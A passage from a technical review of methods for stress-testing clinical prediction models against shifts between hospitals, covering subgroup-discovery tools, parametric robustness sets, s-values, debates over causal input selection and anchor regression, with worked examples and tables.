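2. finds worst-case subsamples of different sizes;
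3. picks the largest one on which performance falls below an acceptable level;
4. fits simple rules, each with up to three features, that distinguish its members from other patients;
5. keeps the rules that describe subgroups with clearly worse performance, after allowing for the number of rules tested.

The model's AUROC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. The acceptable level was 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model, and performance fell below it at a subsample size of about 10%. From that subsample AFISP extracted 13 subgroups, including these:

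| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

A hospital that admits many patients from nursing homes could use such a list to decide what to check before buying the model. The subgroups also resemble the very sick patients on whom the first Epic sepsis model did poorly in Lyons and colleagues' study.

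The AUROCs don't prove that the model handles these patients badly, because patients with respiratory failure may all be at similarly high risk and so be hard to rank. The researchers also found and tested the subgroups in the same data, which may exaggerate the gaps somewhat. But when they retrained the model with more patients from the other hospitals who had anaemia and lung disease, its AUROC rose both in that subgroup and overall, which is direct evidence that at least one gap was partly fixable.

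An exhaustive search can find more subgroups than AFISP. SliceFinder, which checks combinations of features one by one, examined 34,716 combinations of up to two features and flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP found. Many of the 748 described overlapping groups of patients, so an expert would have had to read far more for little extra information. In simulations with one planted weak subgroup, SliceFinder found it about 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. AFISP was much faster with thousands of features.

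Neither program can detect that a model performs poorly on kinds of patients who aren't in the data, and the stress test has the same limit. The five Johns Hopkins hospitals all belonged to one network, so Subbaswamy and colleagues couldn't check whether the model would perform poorly on the same subgroups elsewhere.

### Later methods

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* also tries to explain why a model's performance on a subgroup fell from one hospital to another. After its method, SHIFT, finds evidence of a large drop for some subgroup, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the drop.

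SHIFT is easier to use than the 2021 stress test because it doesn't need a detailed causal graph, but it does need outcomes from the second hospital. Its explanations include every set of variables that the data don't rule out as a possible cause, and a small dataset may rule out few. The researchers therefore leave it to an expert to confirm the true cause.

Another method looks for subgroups whose predicted risks are inaccurate. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, order patients by a characteristic such as age and compare the running share of all outcomes with the running share of all predicted risk. If patients under 60 account for 10% of the deaths but 20% of the predicted deaths, the gap is 10 points. Their "unfairness tree" splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, then repeats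 the process within each group. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the method shuffles the patients' outcomes and predictions together 500 times and allows for the number of characteristics tested.

The tree can adjust for the effect of treatment on outcomes by estimating what would have happened to each patient without treatment. This estimate depends on having recorded the reasons for treating. For six models of death after a heart attack, built with the GUSTO data, the trees repeatedly split on age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. The method can't replace an ordinary calibration check because it compares shares and would miss a model that doubled everybody's predicted risk.

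With images, the features that matter may have no label. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects an enlarged heart, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They used an algorithm to sort the 22,281 test images into 15 clusters based on the model's predictions and image features. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, race and type of view.

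Much of the wider range comes from how the algorithm made the clusters. In the worst cluster, the model labelled nearly every image positive, and 61% of the patients had an enlarged heart, so its accuracy had to be about 0.61. An algorithm that groups images partly by the model's predictions tends to produce clusters like this, even for a good model. The AUROC in that cluster was also lower than overall (0.67 versus 0.86), but the narrow range of predictions could contribute to that.

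Some clusters of X-rays had recognisable features, such as a side view or a pacemaker, but others had no clear explanation. Two clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that experts examine the unexplained images to find what they have in common. Until someone does, another hospital would have to run the same clustering on its own X-rays to learn whether it has many such images.

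Subgroup comparisons can also make a model look better for one group than it is. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model of long-term opioid use after surgery that seemed to work much better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, and the same happened with a second model. Part of the advantage came from which patients were in the sample, so a hospital that relied on the original figures might have overestimated how well the model would work for its own Black patients.

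## How large a shift should be tested?

To run the stress test, an analyst has to choose the size of the worst-case subsample, and a bad choice gives a meaningless answer. In the test-ordering example, clinicians tested 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The worst 10% of those records corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no real hospital does. The model's error on that subsample is 24%, compared with 5.4% on the full data.

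Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that there is often no obvious way to choose the subsample size, and that a size that seems reasonable can imply absurd clinical practice. In their simulated example, clinicians test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, but every worst-case subsample smaller than 27% of the data completely reverses this pattern.

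The objection is weaker for large subsamples. In the test-ordering example, the worst half of the records matches a hospital that tests 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, which is at least conceivable. An analyst can also show these rates to clinicians and discard any subsample size whose rates they find absurd. But a single size applies to every group of patients, so clinicians can't specify that testing varies little between hospitals for the sick and a lot for the healthy.

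### Bounding a change in practice

Thams and colleagues instead ask an expert to name a mechanism that may change, such as how clinicians order a test, and to limit how far it may move. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure the change in log-odds, the logit scale that researchers also use for calibration:

$$P_\delta(W=1|Z) = \sigma(\eta(Z) + \delta_Z)$$

W is the decision to order the test, and Z describes the patient. η(Z) is the current log-odds that a patient with characteristics Z gets an order, δ is the change in those log-odds, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. δ can be the same for all patients or differ between groups.

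Changes in how often clinicians order a test are easier to compare across tests in log-odds than in percentage points. A 10-point increase is modest for a test that clinicians order for 60% of patients, but it makes a test they order for one patient in 10,000 a thousand times as common.

The robustness set contains every distribution that the permitted changes can produce:

$$P_\delta(X,Y) = P(V|W,Z)\,P_\delta(W|Z)\,P(Z), \qquad \delta \in \Delta$$

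As in the 2021 stress test, V is everything that depends on W and Z. Δ is the set of permitted changes, including zero, which leaves the data as they are. An analyst can change several mechanisms at once, for example by varying both the patients' ages and the hospital's testing habits. The method requires each changing distribution to belong to a standard family, such as the normal or Poisson. Yes-or-no variables always meet this requirement.

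In the test-ordering example, suppose the log-odds of a test may move by up to 1 in either direction, separately for the sick and the healthy. The worst case is then a hospital that tests about 60% of the sick and 23% of the healthy, where the model's error is 8.6%. The result depends heavily on the bound:

| Largest change in log-odds | Share of the sick tested | Share of the healthy tested | Worst-case error | Second-order approximation |
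|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 15% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 60% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 35% | 45% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 17% | 69% | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 94% | 22.9% | 37.3% |

When the bound is above about 1.8, the worst-case hospital tests healthy patients more often than sick ones. So the method can also produce absurd hospitals, but the expert can see which limit to tighten.

### Estimating the error after a shift

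The simplest way to estimate the error at a shifted hospital is to reweight the existing patients. Each patient's weight is the density ratio, which is the probability of that patient's test decision after the shift divided by its probability before:

$$w_\delta = e^{\delta W}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta+\delta}}$$

With a bound of 1, the worst-case weights are 0.74 for sick patients who were tested, 2.0 for sick patients who were not, 2.3 for healthy patients who were tested and 0.85 for healthy patients who were not. The weighted errors add up to 86 per 1,000 patients, which is the 8.6% in the table.

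Reweighting becomes unstable when some weights are very large. If eight independent tests all shifted like this one, a healthy patient who had all eight would get a weight of more than 800, and a few such patients could determine the estimate. A shift in a single continuous variable can cause the same problem. Thams and colleagues compare reweighting with their own approximation for estimating the average of a normally distributed input after that average shifts by δ standard deviations. By their formulas, the reweighted estimate has 1.3 times the variance of the approximation when δ is 1, and more than 850 times the variance when δ is 3.

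Searching for the worst shift makes this problem worse, because a search that compares many noisy estimates tends to choose a shift whose estimate is high by chance. The search is also slow, because the reweighted error can have many separate peaks.

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error with a quadratic function of the shift:

$$E_\delta[\ell] \approx E[\ell] + \delta^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

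E[ℓ] is the model's average loss in the existing data. The gradient g shows how fast the loss changes when the shift begins. The matrix H, called the Hessian, shows how this rate itself changes as the shift grows. Neither requires weights. For a yes-or-no order with a separate shift in each group, the gradient for one group is

$$g_z = P(Z=z)\,p_z(1-p_z)\,(\mu_{1z}-\mu_{0z})$$

where p is the group's testing rate, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's error rates on its tested and untested patients. For the sick, this is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.60), or −0.008. The minus sign means that more testing of the sick reduces errors. For the healthy it is about +0.015. The corresponding entry in H is the gradient multiplied by 1 − 2p, which gives 0.005 for the sick and 0.012 for the healthy.

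If the log-odds fall by 1 for sick patients and rise by 1 for healthy ones, the two gradient terms add 2.3 percentage points to the original 5.4%, and the Hessian terms add another 0.8 points. The total is 8.5%, close to the true 8.6%.

With real records, the analyst fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts the order from Z, then estimates g and H from the two models' errors. A computer can then find the worst shift quickly, as long as the expert states the limit in a suitable form. The usual limit is a maximum λ on the overall size of the shift, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is stricter than limiting each change separately, because a large change for one group reduces the change allowed for the other. With λ = 1 in the example, the worst-case error is 7.7%.

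### When the approximation fails

The approximation becomes inaccurate in the last two rows of the table. At a bound of 5, it gives an error of 37%, although no change in testing could raise the error above 24%. The approximation is quadratic, so it keeps rising, while the true error levels off as testing rates approach 0% or 100%.

Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation's error. For a shift of size δ in one variable, it amounts to

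$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\max_{0\le t\le 1}\,|\kappa(t\delta)-\kappa(0)|$$

where κ(u) is the curvature of the expected loss after a shift of size u. The approximation assumes that the curvature stays at κ(0), so it is accurate if the shift is small or the curvature hardly changes on the way. For the worst case with a bound of 1, the same reasoning limits the error to 0.13 percentage points, and the actual error is 0.08.

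The bound is harder to use in practice because it depends on the curvature at shifted hospitals, which an analyst would also have to estimate. Thams and colleagues work out when the bound is loose for a shift in the average of a single input. The approximation is exact if the model's predictions are wrong by the same amount for everyone, but it can be far off if the size of the error changes sharply between similar patients. An example is a model that is accurate up to the age of 80 and unreliable after that, because data from a hospital with mostly younger patients would give little sign of the problem.

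### A test on images of faces

Thams and colleagues' main experiment used artificial images of faces, not patient data, and the model predicted each person's gender. The researchers generated the images from nine attributes, including gender, age group, baldness, glasses and lipstick, using a causal graph they had written. They allowed the eight attributes other than gender to shift, which required 31 changes in log-odds. Because they controlled the image generator, they could produce images from each shifted population and measure the model's true accuracy there.

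They repeated the search on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each. The model's original accuracy was 91.2%. The average results for three limits on the overall size of the shift were:

| Accuracy | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift found by the approximation: true accuracy | 87.4% | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| The same shift: estimate by the approximation | 86.3% | 71.1% | 46.6% |
| The same shift: estimate by reweighting | 86.3% | 71.5% | 62.5% |
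| Shift found by reweighting: true accuracy | 88.9% | 74.6% | 59.6% |
| The same shift: estimate by reweighting | 82.1% | 46.3% | 13.0% |

At λ = 2, the approximation found a more damaging shift than reweighting did in 96% of the validation sets, and it took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting. One typical shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%. This shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

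Reweighting greatly overestimated the damage from shifts it had found, but was fairly accurate for those found by the approximation. The safest procedure in this experiment was to find the shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by reweighting. At λ = 10, the approximation missed some of the most damaging shifts, so neither method reliably found the worst case among very large shifts.

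These results are good evidence that the calculation works when the causal graph is correct and the data include every variable that shifts. Hospital records rarely meet either condition. Thams and colleagues' medical examples simulate laboratory testing, so they don't test whether a bound chosen by clinicians would cover the shift at a real hospital.

There is also little evidence from patients for the older method. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) covers the worst-case subsample, and the application it describes is the original sepsis experiment. More recent clinical work, such as Butler and colleagues' framework, uses causal graphs mainly to decide how to mitigate a shift, which doesn't require specifying how large the shift could be.

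### Where the bound can come from

The most direct way to choose the size of a shift is to use a difference already measured. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' sepsis study, clinicians ordered lactate tests for 11% of patients at one hospital and 23% at another in the same network, a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds. A bound of 1 would therefore cover this difference.

However, two hospitals are too few to show how much practice varies. If hospitals' log-odds follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.9 between two hospitals is compatible with any standard deviation from about 0.3 to 20. Ordering rates from a few dozen hospitals would give a much better estimate. An analyst could then set the bound to cover, say, 95% of hospitals, as a prediction interval does for the AUROC. Published surveys of how often hospitals order a test could supply these rates without any patient records.

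Overall testing rates don't show which patients get the extra tests. In the test-ordering example, clinicians order the test for 17% of all patients. A hospital that tested 60% of the sick and 12% of the healthy would have the same overall rate, even though its log-odds of testing a sick patient are 1 lower. The direction of the change in each group also affects the model's error, which is 6.7% if the log-odds rise by 0.9 for everybody and 8.2% if they rise by 0.9 for the healthy but fall by 0.9 for the sick. Ideally, a survey would report testing rates separately for patients with and without the disease.

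Clinicians can also supply the bound from experience, without thinking in log-odds. A clinician can say that the overall testing rate might fall from 20% to 15%, and a computer can find the matching δ. This works because, when the same shift applies to all patients, each possible overall testing rate corresponds to exactly one value of δ.

Thams and colleagues suggest doing this in rounds. The analyst shows the experts the worst-case error together with the testing rates that produce it, and tightens the limits if the rates are unrealistic. They illustrate the process with a hypothetical conversation about their simulated hospital, where the model's original accuracy is 75%:

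1. With no limits, the worst accuracy is 16%, at a hospital that tests all the healthy and none of the sick.
2. The experts limit how much the change can differ between sick and healthy patients. The worst accuracy rises to 50%, but now the hospital tests nobody.
3. They require the same change for everyone and let the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 percentage points. The worst accuracy is 69%.

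The third answer is the most believable, but the process could easily make a model look safer than it is. Each round removes the worst remaining case, and a developer who wants a good result has a reason to keep going. This risk would be smaller if the experts wrote down their limits before seeing any error rates, although they might then overlook an absurd combination.

The size of the shift to test could also be based on how much patients' recorded characteristics (X) differ between hospitals. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), a paper on carrying estimated effects from one population to another, argues that observed shifts in X can help predict unobserved shifts in P(Y|X). *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses this idea to set a bound in market research, where language models stand in for consumers. It cites a finding by Jin and colleagues that the shift in P(Y|X) is typically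 no larger than the shift in X. Assuming the same of hospitals without checking would be risky, because two emergency departments can treat nearly identical patients and still differ greatly in whom they test.

### Starting from an unacceptable error

Some methods find the smallest shift that would cause a problem, so no bound has to be chosen in advance. People then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that it is easier to name a tolerable error than a plausible shift. They compare this approach with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers found credible partly because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could have otherwise explained the link.

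Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings. The s-value measures how easily a change in the population could reduce an estimate θ, such as the average benefit of a treatment, to zero:

$$s = \max_P\, e^{-D_{KL}(P\|P_0)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(P)=0$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a shifted distribution P differs from the distribution of the data, P₀. It is the average, over the shifted population, of the logarithm of how much more common each kind of person has become. An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift could reverse the finding, and a value near 0 means the finding is stable. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating any s-value above 0.6 as a warning. For an average of normally distributed values, such a value means the average is less than about one standard deviation from zero.

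The s-value can be high even when a finding is statistically convincing. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculated it for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but have the same regression slope and p-value (0.002). The s-values were 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0.

Another version of the s-value lets only chosen variables shift. In a trial of an American job-training programme, the estimated average gain in earnings was $820. A change in the participants' ages, education or previous earnings could, on its own, have turned that gain into a loss. When the researchers split the trial into two differing groups of participants, they estimated a gain of $1,637 in one and a loss of $848 in the other. Adjusting the training data to match the test group's averages on those three variables brought the estimate closer to that group's true value. An analyst with a clinical model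 could use s-values in the same way to decide which averages to request from a new hospital.

To apply this to a clinical model, let θ be the difference between its error and the highest error a hospital will accept. In the test-ordering example, suppose that limit is 8%:

| What may change | Smallest divergence that raises the error to 8% | s-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| How many patients are sick, and who gets the test | 0.028 | 0.97 |
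| Only who gets the test | 0.041 | 0.96 |

If anything may change, the easiest way to raise the error is to include more of the patients the model got wrong, which takes very little change. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes the same point about findings in general, since very small arbitrary shifts can usually reverse the sign of an estimate. When only testing may change, the divergence has to be about seven times as large. But all three s-values are far above the suggested threshold of 0.6, so it would give the same warning in all three cases.

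The same calculation is easier to interpret in log-odds. The worst-case error reaches 8% when the log-odds of testing can move by about 0.85 in each group. Two real hospitals differed by 0.9 in their overall log-odds, so a cautious buyer would probably not dismiss a shift of this size. A buyer who starts from a tolerable error still has to judge how much hospitals vary, but only to decide whether one specific shift is plausible.

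Estimating the smallest damaging shift also takes more data when the tolerable error is high compared with the usual error, because the estimate then depends on rare, very large losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this when losses have no upper limit. The problem matters less for a yes-or-no error, which can't exceed 1, than for errors in predicting outcomes such as cost or waiting time.

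### Sets defined by statistical distance

Researchers can also set a maximum divergence from the original data distribution and look for the model's largest error within that limit. This requires only one number from the expert and no causal graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that the worst-case subsample method searches a set of distributions of this kind, but also keeps the distribution of the immutable variables fixed.

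Without such restrictions, the sets usually give estimates that are too pessimistic. In an example from Thams and colleagues, a model is right for 80% of patients, but if the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.6 or more, the set includes a population in which the model is wrong about everyone. A clinician also cannot tell whether two hospitals differ by 1.6 without data from both, and even then the number would combine differences in age, illness, testing and everything else on record.

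The methods ask the expert for different things:

| Method | What the expert must supply |
|---|---|
| Worst-case subsample | Which variables may change, which must stay fixed, and a subsample size |
| Parametric robustness set | Which mechanisms may change, what each depends on, and how far each may move |
| s-value or stability | A finding or a tolerable error, then a judgement on whether the shift found is plausible |
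| Distance-based set | A maximum divergence |

For a question about one practice, such as test ordering, the parametric set seems best if clinicians know roughly how much that practice varies. If nobody knows what may change, the variable-specific s-value is a reasonable way to find which variables deserve attention.

### How a wrong graph or bound misleads

If the graph is wrong, the analyst may test a change that couldn't happen. For example, if the graph omits one of the clinicians' reasons for testing, such as age, a simulated change in testing also changes the mix of patients. The same thing happens in the worst-case subsample when Z omits the severity of sepsis. Thams and colleagues note that the calculation still runs with such a graph, but the result no longer describes a change in practice.

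A stress test can miss a failure completely if the analyst gets the direction of causation wrong. In van Amsterdam's account of case mix, that direction determines which distribution the analyst varies. If a disease causes the findings, a diagnostic model's predicted risks become too high when the disease becomes rarer. An analyst who thought the findings caused the disease would instead vary how common the findings are and hold fixed the risk for patients with the same findings, so the test would show good calibration at every simulated hospital.

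A bound that is too wide can make a hospital reject a useful model because of practices that don't exist, while one that is too narrow gives false reassurance. In the test-ordering example, a buyer who accepts errors of up to 8% would approve the model under a bound of 0.5 but reject it under a bound of 1. Analysts should therefore report the error over a range of bounds, so that readers can use the bound that matches how much they think hospitals vary.

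However large a shift in test ordering is tested, the result does not cover changes in anything else, such as how the laboratory measures lactate. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case estimate can be misleadingly optimistic when the specified shifts leave out an important real change.

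## Does causal knowledge predict which models hold up?

Causal knowledge could make clinical models more reliable in two ways. Developers could use it to choose a model's inputs, keeping those that cause the outcome and dropping those that are only correlated with it. Analysts could use it to choose what to vary in a stress test, such as how clinicians order lactate tests. Most of the evidence is about choosing inputs. Poor results for that use don't necessarily count against stress tests, which can be run on any finished model regardless of how its inputs were chosen.

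### Why causes should be stable

The argument for causal inputs is that the way direct causes produce an outcome should stay the same when other things change. Smoking damages lungs the same way everywhere, but how often doctors order chest scans for smokers depends on local habit. A model that has learned this mechanism should therefore stay correct even if the patients and the hospital's habits change.

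Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the formal version:

$$\theta_{causal} = \arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ E_Q[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))]$$

Here f is a predictor with coefficients θ, and ℓ is its loss. The set 𝒬 contains every distribution that could result from forcing the inputs to take other values, however extreme, while leaving the outcome's mechanism unchanged. The predictor built on the direct causes has the lowest worst-case loss over this set. This holds only if the data include all the direct causes, the mechanism is the same at the new hospital, and the hospitals differ only through such changes to the inputs.

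The guarantee covers shifts of any size, so it may be a poor guide when shifts are small. Suppose the severity of an illness, Y, is the sum of a known cause X and an unrecorded contribution with a standard deviation of 1. A blood marker S equals the severity plus a measurement error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only the cause predicts X, and its mean squared error is 1 at every hospital. A model that uses both inputs predicts the midpoint between X and S, which halves the error to 0.5. At a hospital whose laboratory reads d units too high, the error of this second model is

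$$0.5 + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

This exceeds 1 only if d is more than about 1.4. The cause-only model would have the better worst case if laboratories could differ by any amount, but the model with the marker is better at every hospital if they never differ by more than one unit.

Relying only on causes is especially limiting in diagnosis, because most of the useful findings are effects of the disease. In the causal graph for the sepsis model, age is the only recorded cause of sepsis, so a developer who followed the rule strictly would have to drop the vital signs and the lactate result.

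### Sixteen tests of causal inputs

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some domains of each dataset, such as regions or types of insurance, and tested them on another.

They sorted the features in each task with the help of published research, information from government agencies and a medical practitioner:

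- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, along with any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and having ever smoked regularly. Weight, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

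With each set of features, the researchers trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. They also tried five causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation, which aims to learn a representation of the inputs for which the same predictor is best in every training domain. They tuned each method 50 times and picked the version with the best accuracy in the training domains, since a developer wouldn't have outcomes from the new domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

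In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used only the causal ones. In seven tasks, the causal features were so uninformative that models using only those features mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

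Causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, because the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them.

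The special causal methods need at least two training domains, which eight of the tasks had. On those eight tasks, they never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Some subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether students at different schools would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is plainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

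They suggest a reason why using all the features works. If domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the most accurate predictor in one domain is also the most accurate in the others. A flexible model with all the features and enough data will come close to that predictor.

### What the health tasks compared

Eight of the 16 tasks concern health or healthcare use, but none of them tests a model at a new hospital:

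| Task | Trained on | Tested on | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people | People of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Length of intensive care stay | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
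| Readmission with diabetes | Other routes of admission | Emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Lead in blood | Higher-income families | Lower-income families | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | First 47 hours in intensive care | Later hours | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Healthcare use | Public insurance | Private insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 |

The data on hospital deaths come from MIMIC, which covers a single hospital. Patients there with different insurance share a laboratory and mostly see the same doctors, so the practices that vary between hospitals probably differed little between the training and test data.

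In the sepsis task, the researchers considered 39 of the 40 inputs arguably causal. The exception was the hospital each record came from, so comparing the two larger feature sets in this task shows only whether including the hospital as an input helps a model.

The smallest feature sets are a weak test of the theory, which requires all the direct causes. For death in hospital, the five causal features were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. These include nothing about the patient's illness, so they are unlikely to predict death well anywhere. Nastl and Hardt accept that their findings don't contradict the theory, but argue that real tabular data rarely meet its assumptions. This is a serious practical objection because hospital records don't meet them either.

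Their simulations, which varied the size and type of shift, also support the theory in one situation. The causal features alone did better than all features together only when the anti-causal features were the only ones to shift and the shift was strong. This exception is narrow, but it resembles a change in how a hospital measures symptoms or orders tests, since both depend on the disease.

### The dispute over the causal labels

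Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the features in the causal group were not stable. They looked at three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome differed between the training and test domains. Many of the causal and arguably causal features were among those that had shifted the most, including race and place of birth in the income task. Many non-causal features had barely shifted, so a model that used them had reliable information that the causal model lacked.

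Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors affected both the features and the outcome. At least one of their examples has a third explanation. In the insurance task, models were trained on people without a disability and tested on people with one. The features that shifted included difficulty seeing and difficulty thinking or remembering, which presumably nobody in the training data had. These features may well be causes, but a model can't learn their effect without examples. The same lack of overlap limits reweighting and stress tests.

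To show when causal inputs should win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature and **r** holds the non-causal ones. In the training data, s was 1. When it was still 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When it was −1, so that every non-causal relation had reversed, the model with only the causal feature did better.

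If x and **r** are independent, using **r** adds error proportional to (1 − s)², and ignoring it adds error proportional to s². The causal model therefore has lower error once s falls below one half, which is when the non-causal relations have lost more than half their strength, even if they haven't completely reversed.

However, the equation would produce the same data if **r** were a second set of causes whose effects changed. The simulation is good evidence that unstable inputs are dangerous, but no evidence that causal inputs are the stable ones. Nastl and Hardt point out that causal effects can vary too. Smaller school classes, for example, may have improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

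The two sides disagree less than it seems. Machlanski and colleagues accept that non-causal features can be stable and useful, such as the symptoms a doctor uses to diagnose an illness, and that a causal model may not be the better choice when the shift is small. They criticise the original study for not checking whether features were stable before including them. But this check requires outcomes from more than one domain, which a developer with data from only one hospital doesn't have.

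Nastl and Hardt think it is now up to advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. That seems fair for any claim that causal inputs usually make models more robust, because a simulation can show that such datasets are possible but not that hospitals produce them.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

The same pattern had appeared earlier in research on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods across seven collections of datasets. In many such benchmarks, the models most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on new data, which researchers call "accuracy on the line". If models often relied on misleading shortcuts, some of the best models on familiar data would probably do badly on new data.

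*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern comes from the choice of datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the cows in the test photographs also stand on grass, the shortcut helps in the test too, and a method that removes it will look worse.

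In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo state that a test is fair only if the non-causal relations either reverse in the new data or become much weaker relative to the noise. The calculation with s above is a simple case of this.

Counting only datasets with such reversals as fair tests risks circularity, because causal methods will tend to do better on them. There are real clinical examples, such as the risk factors for *Clostridium difficile* that were protective at another medical centre, and the pneumonia shortcut that stopped working on X-rays from Indiana. But a hospital needs to know how often other hospitals differ in this way, and a few published failures don't show that.

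An average over all the new data can also hide a harmful shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the new data on which models that did better on familiar data did not tend to do better. They found such subsets, and the examples in them shared recognisable features. Because this kind of search looks for exceptions, it can't show that a model is bad overall. But the average could badly mislead a hospital that treats many patients of the affected kind.

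### Training on differences between hospitals

Some methods train a model on data from several hospitals and penalise it for relying on anything that behaves differently between them, so no expert has to say which inputs are causes. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five such methods in intensive care and found no consistent benefit, but two newer studies report better results.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine intensive care databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. Their models predicted circulatory failure, acute kidney injury, and future levels of lactate and creatinine. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

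$$\sum_e \left[\sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\right]$$

where r is the difference between a patient's actual and predicted value, r̄ is its average in database e, and n is the number of observations there. If γ is 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictions that are too high on average in one database and too low in another.

The example with the blood marker shows what this does. Suppose a developer trains on two equally large hospitals, one whose laboratory reads 0.5 units too high and one whose laboratory reads 0.5 too low. Ordinary least squares gives the marker a weight of 0.44. With γ = 10, the weight falls to 0.22. The mean squared error at a new hospital is then:

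| Laboratory error at the new hospital | Ordinary least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 10 | Cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

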